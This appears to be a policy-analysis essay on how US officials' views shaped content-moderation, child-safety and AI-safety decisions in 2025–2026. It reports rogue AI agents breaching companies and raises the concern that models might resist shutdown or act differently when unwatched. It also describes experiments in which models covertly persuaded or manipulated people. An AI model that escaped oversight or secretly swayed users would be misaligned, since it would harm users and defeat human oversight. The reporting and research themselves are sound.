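Official doubt is a poor explanation for these changes. Musk had said before he bought Twitter that it removed too much speech, and he needed to save money. He also accepted a heavy loss of business, saying in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Under the cost model, losing that many customers would normally lead a company to keep a safeguard.

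Other platforms were also cutting costs after an advertising slump. Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, including some people who worked on misinformation. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. Republicans had by then won the House of Representatives and started investigating the platforms, so politics is harder to rule out as a reason for YouTube's decision.

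### How officials made moderation riskier

The pressure against moderation built up in stages:

- In May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration, arguing that it had coerced platforms into removing lawful speech. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many officials from urging platforms to remove such posts, and the State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook the next day. The Supreme Court threw the case out in June 2024, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the removals they complained of. Justice Barrett pointed out that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgment.
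- In February 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed five large technology companies for their communications with the government. It also investigated academics who studied false stories about elections. By mid-2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known research groups, had lost most of its staff.
- On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States.
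- On January 20, Trump signed an order against "federal censorship". In February the FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and invited people to report platforms that had banned them or hidden their posts.
- In June 2025 the FTC approved a merger of two advertising giants, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that they not steer clients' money away from publishers because of their politics.
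- In September 2025 YouTube told the House committee that it would let people return whom it had banned under its old rules on COVID and elections.

Most of these officials objected to the remedy for misinformation. Trump's order accused the previous government of suppressing lawful speech "under the guise of" fighting misinformation, and didn't discuss how much damage false stories do. Vice President JD Vance came closer to calling the harm a pretext in a February 2025 speech in Munich, when he dismissed "misinformation" and "disinformation" as ugly Soviet-era words. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for studies of misinformation, again citing free speech, which will make it harder to learn who was right about the harm.

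Muris had only made a privacy law less likely, whereas these officials made it risky to keep a safeguard. The company in the cost model pays $10 million a year for a safeguard and would expect to lose $11 million without it. If keeping the safeguard also brings a 20% chance of a $25 million penalty, its expected cost rises to $15 million, and the company should drop it even though nothing else has changed.

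The amounts are realistic. Trump had sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for suspending him after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled for $25 million in January 2025, X for about $10 million in February and YouTube for $24.5 million in September. A federal judge had already dismissed the suit against Twitter in 2022, so fear of losing in court probably wasn't the only motive for settling. The FTC's condition on the advertising merger affected another part of the model, pressure from advertisers. The risk that they would avoid platforms full of hate or lies had been one of the main commercial reasons to moderate.

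### Why Meta ended fact-checking

Meta can't have saved much money by cutting fact-checking. It said in 2022 that it had spent more than $100 million on it since 2016, which is under $20 million a year. Its revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave other reasons. He said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased, that automated filters made too many mistakes, and that the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point". Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been errors. Trump said "probably" when a reporter asked him whether Meta had acted in response to his threats.

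Zuckerberg had long said he didn't want Meta to be an arbiter of truth, so he may have welcomed an excuse to end fact-checking in the United States. But Meta ended it just when the penalty for fact-checking rose. The company kept paying fact-checkers in other countries, including in the EU, where the law requires large platforms to reduce such risks. If Meta had concluded that fact-checking didn't work, it would have had little reason to keep it abroad.

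In the United States, Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which users write corrections and the platform shows those rated helpful by people with differing views. A company might be expected to respond this way when officials dislike a remedy, by substituting one they can accept. But Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations, mostly acting on those only after a user complained. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

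### What happened to hate and falsehoods

Meta reported a large drop in enforcement and a small rise in some harms in the first quarter after the announcement. Facebook and Instagram removed about 1.6 billion items from January to March 2025, a third fewer than in the previous quarter. They removed half as much spam and 29% less hateful content. Meta also said its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half.

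The company also estimates "prevalence", the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These increases are small in absolute terms, but with billions of users, even a hundredth of a percentage point is a great many views. The figures also exclude posts that broke the old rules but are allowed under Meta's looser ones. Meta publishes no prevalence figure for misinformation, so its reports cannot show whether ending fact-checking had an effect.

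Outsiders have better data on X. Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, tracked posts from January 2022 to June 2023. After Musk bought the platform, the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before, and likes on hateful posts doubled. They found no drop in the activity of fake accounts, which Musk had promised to remove. The rise began shortly before the purchase, and they could not attribute it to any particular policy.

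Nobody has a comparably clean measure of false content, so the best evidence is about the tools used against it. Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, some of whom saw fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. The warnings reduced belief in the headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. They also worked, though less well, among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

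Community Notes can also be effective. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44% relative to similar posts without one. But notes that arrived late had little effect, and more than 90% of proposed notes never appear. Notes may therefore work better alongside fact-checking than as a replacement for it.

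Research on the harm itself gives the officials' doubts some support. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how links on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID vaccine in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced it by only 0.05 percentage points per user, because few people saw them. Unflagged stories, many of which had alarming headlines but accurately reported rare deaths after vaccination, reduced it by 2.3 points. Flagged falsehoods may have done little damage because the safeguards kept them from spreading. But the study suggests that fact-checkers were working on a small part of the problem, and that Meta could not have removed most of the rest without suppressing true stories.

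### Child safety at the same companies

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about misinformation but agreed that platforms harm children. In October 2023, more than 40 states sued Meta over harm to young users. The Senate voted 91 to 3 in July 2024 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to protect minors. In May 2025, Trump signed a law against posting intimate images of people without their consent.

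The platforms added safeguards for teenagers throughout this period, including the months when they were dropping those against misinformation:

- TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18 in 2023, although teenagers could enter a passcode to continue.
- Instagram introduced "Teen Accounts" in September 2024, the day before a House committee took up the Kids Online Safety Act. The accounts are private by default and limit who can send messages, and children under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.
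- Meta extended these accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025, in the same week that it stopped fact-checking in the United States.
- YouTube began estimating American users' ages in August 2025. It turns off personalized ads for those it judges to be under 18 and limits how often they see some kinds of videos.

When Meta narrowed its automatic scanning in January 2025, it kept the scans for child sexual exploitation, terrorism, drugs and fraud. This matches the cost model's first prediction, because safeguards against the harm that officials disparaged shrank while those against the harm they accepted grew.

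X's record is a reason not to read too much into that pattern, because it suggests that an owner's opinions can produce the same difference as official doubt. The company suspended 104,565 accounts for hateful conduct in the second half of 2021 and 2,361 in the first half of 2024, while suspensions for child sexual exploitation rose from 2.3 million in 2022 to 12.4 million in 2023. A few days before a Senate hearing on child sexual exploitation in January 2024, X announced plans to hire 100 moderators in Texas to work on it. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, partly because X now often hides hateful posts instead of suspending their authors. But the difference emerged under an administration that considered both harms real.

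Meta's removals also match this pattern less closely than its announcements do. In the first quarter of 2025, it took down 36% fewer items for endangering children, a larger drop than for hateful content. Fewer mistaken removals or fewer violations could explain this, but so could filter changes that affected both the harms officials accepted and those they doubted.

Some of the new safeguards for teenagers may be weak. In September 2025 a group including Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and researchers at New York University and Northeastern University reported testing 47 safety features on Instagram. They judged that eight worked as promised, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta disputed the findings. The testers included campaigners for stricter rules, but anyone can repeat their tests by opening a teenager's account. If they are right,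 political pressure produced more announcements than working protections, much as it did with the privacy programs.

Officials can agree even when the science is unsettled. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it thought some uses harm some teenagers. The evidence that sexual predators use platforms to reach children is much stronger.

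### The verdicts of March 2026

The platforms faced a threat from lawsuits over children that they never faced over misinformation. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the award was to compensate her and half to punish the companies, with Meta responsible for 70%. The jurors voted 10 to 2 against the companies on every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America (2026). One juror said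 afterward, "We wanted them to feel it." Both companies promised to appeal. Meta said that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, and Google said that YouTube isn't a social media site.

Meta's share of the Los Angeles award was $4.2 million, about what the company earned in revenue every 11 minutes in 2025. The threat comes from the number of similar claims. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the decision could influence thousands of other lawsuits. If 2,000 plaintiffs each had a one-in-four chance of winning as much from Meta, its expected liability would be $2.1 billion. A liability that size would justify far more spending on teenagers' safety than any rule the FTC was likely to write.

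The lawsuits began early enough that they could have prompted the features of 2023 to 2025, though the verdicts came too late to do so. When Meta introduced Teen Accounts, it already faced claims from most states and many families, and a bill with overwhelming support in the Senate. Its different treatment of the two harms therefore reflects pressure from the courts and worried parents as well as the views of officials in Washington.

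Failure-to-warn liability could lead platforms to make their products safer, but it may also lead them to stop looking for harm. A company is more exposed if its own researchers have found a danger, because their reports help to prove what it knew. Plaintiffs have relied heavily on Meta's internal studies of teenagers, some of which a former employee, Frances Haugen, made public in 2021.

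## Which AI harms have US officials doubted, and which have they taken seriously?

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order also dealt with discrimination, jobs and faked images. Because it covered so many harms, its revocation is poor evidence of which ones the new officials doubted. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, they complained that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is an objection to regulation and doesn't show that they doubted the harms.

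Their speeches and later documents allow a finer sorting:

| Harm | Position in 2025 | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI systems | Doubted | No visible change |
| Misinformation | Doubted, unless a foreign government spreads it | No visible change |
| Mass job loss | Dismissed in speeches, but the Action Plan proposed studying it | No visible change |
| Loss of control over AI | Dismissed in speeches, but the Action Plan proposed research on it | Unclear |
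| Cyberattacks | Accepted | Accepted, with voluntary testing before release |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Accepted | Accepted, with little new action |
| Harm to children | Accepted | Accepted |
| Misuse by foreign governments | Accepted | Accepted |

### The doubted harms

The Action Plan proposed striking diversity from the federal risk guide and demanded that agencies buy AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas". An order issued with the plan required agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

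Biden's order had addressed software that treats people worse because of their race or sex, while Trump's officials worried about political bias in chatbots. They did not argue in the plan that hiring or lending software already treats people fairly, so they mostly distrusted efforts to correct racial or sex bias. Still, a developer that sells to the government could reasonably conclude that correcting a model for racial bias had become riskier than leaving it alone.

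In a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance belittled the harm of misinformation and objected to European rules against it. He criticized the rules for "policing so-called misinformation", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said it was one thing to stop a predator from preying on a child online and "something quite different" to keep adults from an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

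Vance took falsehoods more seriously when a hostile government spread them. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records him telling the same audience that foreign adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech" and had created propaganda to undermine other nations' security. He promised to block such efforts. Under the Action Plan, federal researchers would likewise check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. A company could therefore expect officials to approve if it exposed a Chinese influence campaign but to be angry if it labeled an American politician's false post, even if the same team did both.

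Vance was blunter about jobs. In Paris, he said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point". Yet the plan his administration published five months later recommended retraining money for people who lose their jobs to AI. It also proposed a research hub at the Labor Department to track AI's effect on employment and plan for a range of outcomes. Officials would not need these measures if they were certain that AI would displace nobody, so Vance's remarks count only as a statement of doubt. Officials proposed to measure job losses more closely, whereas they cancelled research grants on misinformation.

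### Sacks against the "doomers"

Officials argued their doubts about losing control of AI more fully than their other doubts. Vance set the tone in Paris when he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also suggested that large companies might ask for safety rules to hold back competitors, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*, though he conceded toward the end of his remarks that safety concerns mattered.

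David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to bring disaster. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his reasons:

- Five large American companies were competing hard, so no single one had gained all the power.
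- Open models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost.
- Businesses would probably use many specialized applications instead of a single superintelligence.
- Models could not set their own goals. People had to prompt them heavily, verify the output and repeat the process to get anything valuable.

The first three are reasons to doubt that one company's model will far outpace all the others. They have little bearing on loss of control, because several competing companies can each lose control of a model, and competition leaves them less time for testing. The fourth reason is relevant to loss of control, but it described the models of mid-2025, and Sacks himself warned that the situation could change. A year later, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that rogue AI agents had breached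 companies.

Sacks also attacked the motives of people who warned about AI harms. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him referring to a "doomer industrial complex" and a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He publicly made the second accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, going beyond doubt to hostility toward a company over its safety work.

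At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that a "fit of pessimism" and a mass of state laws could make America lose the AI race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. He cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Even if pessimism does the damage he described, the pessimists could still be right about AI's harms.

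Other officials were less dismissive on paper. The Action Plan says that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes it hard to predict what a system will do. It recommends a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on interpretability (working out why a model produces an output) and on ways to control AI systems. The motive was practical, since commanders can't rely on a system in a life-or-death situation if nobody can say how it will behave. But researchers who worry about an AI takeover want much the same research, so a lab could present its work on control to this government as a contribution to national defense.

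### What "demonstrable risks" left in

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing AI models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

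The new name dropped the word "safety", but the center was to keep much of the institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models. Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors and covert influence in foreign systems. Bias and loss of control were not on the list. Requiring risks to be "demonstrable" also favors harms that people can already test for. A tester can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, but it is harder to demonstrate that a future model will resist being shut down.

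Officials were willing to go beyond voluntary measures on biological weapons. The Action Plan warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. It recommended that every institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also called for enforcement to replace the existing voluntary assurances. These rules would apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers, but the only measure the plan proposed for AI developers was government testing in partnership with them.

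Harm to children was the least controversial of the accepted harms. The plan praised the 2025 law against posting intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. That September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. In December, Trump asked his staff to draft a federal override of state AI laws that would exempt laws on child safety.

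### Mythos and the turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, then called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Platformer reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. At the same time, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

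On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. It was less of a change for CAISI, which would do the testing, because its predecessor had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

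The White House also prepared an executive order and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on May 21. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

He signed an order without a ceremony on June 2. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed version gave it up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

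*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, sets up the process as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the hacking ability of AI models.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as banks or utilities that want to fix their own systems first.
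5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step by the developer is voluntary, and the order may not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On social media, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation. Under the cost model, this was an unusually clear signal to companies that binding rules were unlikely, even for a harm that alarmed the government.

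Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but said the administration was belatedly redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a step in the right direction but feared that the government could use the NSA director's discretion to punish companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

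### A framework that few people could read

The administration finished the detailed testing framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The tests and thresholds were classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself was not classified, but the White House still shared it only with a select group of companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

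People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art" or "national security risk" (*Scoop*, 2026). It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Excluding open models is hard to justify by the size of the danger, because a developer can cut off access to a closed model but can't recall an open one that people have downloaded. The exclusion does fit the Action Plan's goal of making American open models a global standard.

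The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So outsiders could not tell which models the government had tested or what counted as failing. Biden's order had at least set a public threshold for reporting, based on the computation used to train a model.

Any alarm Trump himself felt did not last long. In mid-September, as prominent AI leaders asked for more government oversight, he played down the need for new guardrails, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). On September 29 he announced an accord under which AI companies would police themselves. The same day he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet. On that occasion, Vance praised working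 with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that would include Vance and Bessent. He chose the director of national intelligence to lead it, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The choice suggests that Trump still saw AI largely as a security matter, though a new body's leadership is weak evidence of what it will do.

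### Which doubts did the turn reverse?

Officials had never doubted that AI could help hackers, so it is easy to overstate their shift in 2026. The Action Plan had already warned that the most powerful systems might pose new risks "in the near future" from cyberattacks and weapons, and had recommended that CAISI test them with their developers. The agreements of May 2026 carried out that recommendation almost ten months later. Mythos changed how soon officials expected the danger and how much they were willing to do about it. They dropped part of their objection to government testing before release, but still refused to make it compulsory.

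Platformer describes a larger reversal, from "sneering dismissal of safety concerns" to "mild panic". Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which had an interest in that story, but he is right about the speeches. Officials who had mocked warnings about powerful AI were now calling bankers to emergency meetings. The tone may have changed partly because different officials were speaking, since Sacks had left his White House post for a seat on an advisory council by early May.

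Officials' doubts about bias and misinformation did not change. Neither harm appears in the June order, and when the White House defended the order, it again cited free speech, its main argument against work on misinformation. The order didn't address job losses either.

It is harder to tell how seriously officials take loss of control. The order covers hacking, which a runaway model could use to escape its developer's computers, but treats it as something people do with AI. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI agents to break into systems, and no part of the order addresses whether a model might do so on its own. The tests it calls for measure what a model can do, not how it tends to behave when nobody is watching. The breaches by rogue agents that summer gave officials a reason to test for that behavior too, but the public can't know whether they have added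 such tests to the framework because it is unpublished.

Discrimination and cyberattack are the best pair for comparing doubted and accepted harms inside one company, because official positions on both were fairly steady from January 2025 and the same developers work on both. Job loss is a poor test because speeches and policy disagreed about it and a developer has few safeguards against it to cut. Loss of control is also a poor test because a company could have read the Action Plan as encouragement and Sacks's posts as a warning.

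### Britain and the European Union

Britain made a similar change of emphasis three days after Vance spoke in Paris. On February 14, 2025, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

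The list closely resembles the one Lutnick issued in June, but the British government did not accuse anyone of exaggerating the other harms, and it left discrimination to existing regulators. The institute also kept studying loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund, with foreign and private partners, for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Britain narrowed its testing body's work without expressing skepticism about the harms it dropped, so without Lutnick's remarks, the narrowing of CAISI's work would be weak evidence that US officials doubted those harms.

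In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and EU lawmakers agreed to a delay in 2026. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. It also wanted to cut costs for European business. These reasons concern the remedy and its cost rather than whether the harm is real, but the delay still gave a company preparing to test its hiring software for bias more than an extra year, just as it would have if officials had called bias a myth.

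The Commission did not propose the same delay for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the EU's code of practice for them lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. American companies that sell such models in Europe therefore have to consider loss of control, which Trump's June order does not mention.

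## Did AI companies cut safeguards against the harms officials doubted?

Two months after Vice President Vance played down misinformation in Paris, OpenAI stopped requiring a persuasion test before releasing a new model. This is the clearest case of an AI company dropping a published safeguard against a harm that US officials doubted. By contrast, the leading developers mostly kept their published discrimination tests, though they added new ones for political bias, and several paid for research or training related to job loss.

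### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion along with weapons, hacking and autonomy. The company rated each model's risk and promised not to release any model rated above "medium". It reserved the top persuasion rating for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 medium for persuasion. In early 2025 it reported that its reasoning models argued more persuasively than roughly 80 to 90% of a comparison group from a Reddit debating forum.

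The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the risks from persuasion needed society-wide solutions.

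OpenAI kept its other rules on political use. It still banned political campaigning and lobbying with its products, told its models not to manipulate political views, and investigated influence operations, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also supported state bills in Florida and California on labeling the origin of AI content. In June 2025 it reported on ten cases of misuse, about four of which probably came from China, so some of the work it kept dealt with foreign propaganda, which US officials did take seriously.

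Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI fakes, wondered whether OpenAI was motivated simply by revenue. But a safety researcher at another organization found the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is less clearly harmful than helping someone build a weapon.

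The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", the framework's label for risks that need more study before OpenAI can track them. He also disputed that the harm could be remedied, because a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing was wrong, leaving them no reason to undo the damage. No known model is that persuasive, but a framework for preparing in advance should cover abilities that don't exist yet.

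OpenAI's definition of severe harm is almost enough by itself to exclude persuasion. A chatbot that swung an election would kill nobody directly, so the harm would not count unless someone could assign it a very large monetary cost. That is a defensible way to set priorities, and OpenAI could adopt it without believing that persuasion is harmless.

The persuasion tests were probably cheap compared with training a model, but the promise to hold back a high-risk model could have cost OpenAI far more in lost sales, and models were getting more persuasive. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to drop the category regardless of what Vance thought.

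OpenAI still trained its models to refuse after it dropped the test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Several leading models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, even with their standard safeguards on, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The framework alone would not reveal this safeguard, so both the framework and the refusals are needed to see that OpenAI ended routine testing but still had protections in its models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still listed only the same three tracked categories.

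### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the danger as models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. This is narrower than persuasion, because Google counts honest argument from facts as beneficial and uses "manipulation" only for exploiting people's emotional or mental weaknesses.

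Google also developed a way to measure harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told a model to manipulate people about simulated investments or dietary supplements, then measured how often it tried and whether it succeeded. The model was least successful on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a single persuasion score could mislead. The studies don't show what would happen outside a controlled setting.

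Google has kept the manipulation category since. The company labels it exploratory, but in April 2026 it raised the recommended protection against theft for models that cross the manipulation, weapons or hacking thresholds (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to assessing manipulation, including a section on outside testing. Its chapter on how well safeguards against misuse hold up has headings for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation. Google may therefore be spending more on measuring manipulation than on blocking it.

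The same US officials governed both companies, so the officials' doubt can't explain why OpenAI dropped the subject and Google took it up. European rules may explain part of the difference. When OpenAI made its change, the latest draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had made testing for threats to democracy voluntary, according to Goldman and Kahn. The final code, published that July, named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing it must assess. Google revised its framework two months later.

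OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation because the law requires it to assess the risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers manipulation along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But OpenAI says its earlier framework, which still leaves manipulation off its list of the worst dangers, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

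### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can out-argue people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Many had time to prepare, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

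| Persuader | Average gain in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasive conversations contained more factual claims, but the claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and participants were bad at noticing false ones. This gives companies a reason to test for accuracy as well as persuasiveness.

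In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Among people reached again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

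The tested models included OpenAI's. Under its old framework, the company might have had to explain why a model that out-argued world champions did not count as high-risk, or what safeguards reduced the danger.

But the participants had agreed to a long conversation about politics, which few people choose to have with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states first used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

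Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The effect on a broader three-question scale was small but statistically significant. One open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The secret effort failed partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen it mentioned. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, and the share rose to 60%. But even people who had received the arguments were persuaded much less than those who had the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is weak persuasion. Targeted users also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

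A determined company might get larger effects than Velez and colleagues, who gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. But they chose a topic on which few people hold firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. If a third of voters used a tampered chatbot and it changed how 1% of them voted, about a third of a percent of all votes would change, enough to decide only a very close race.

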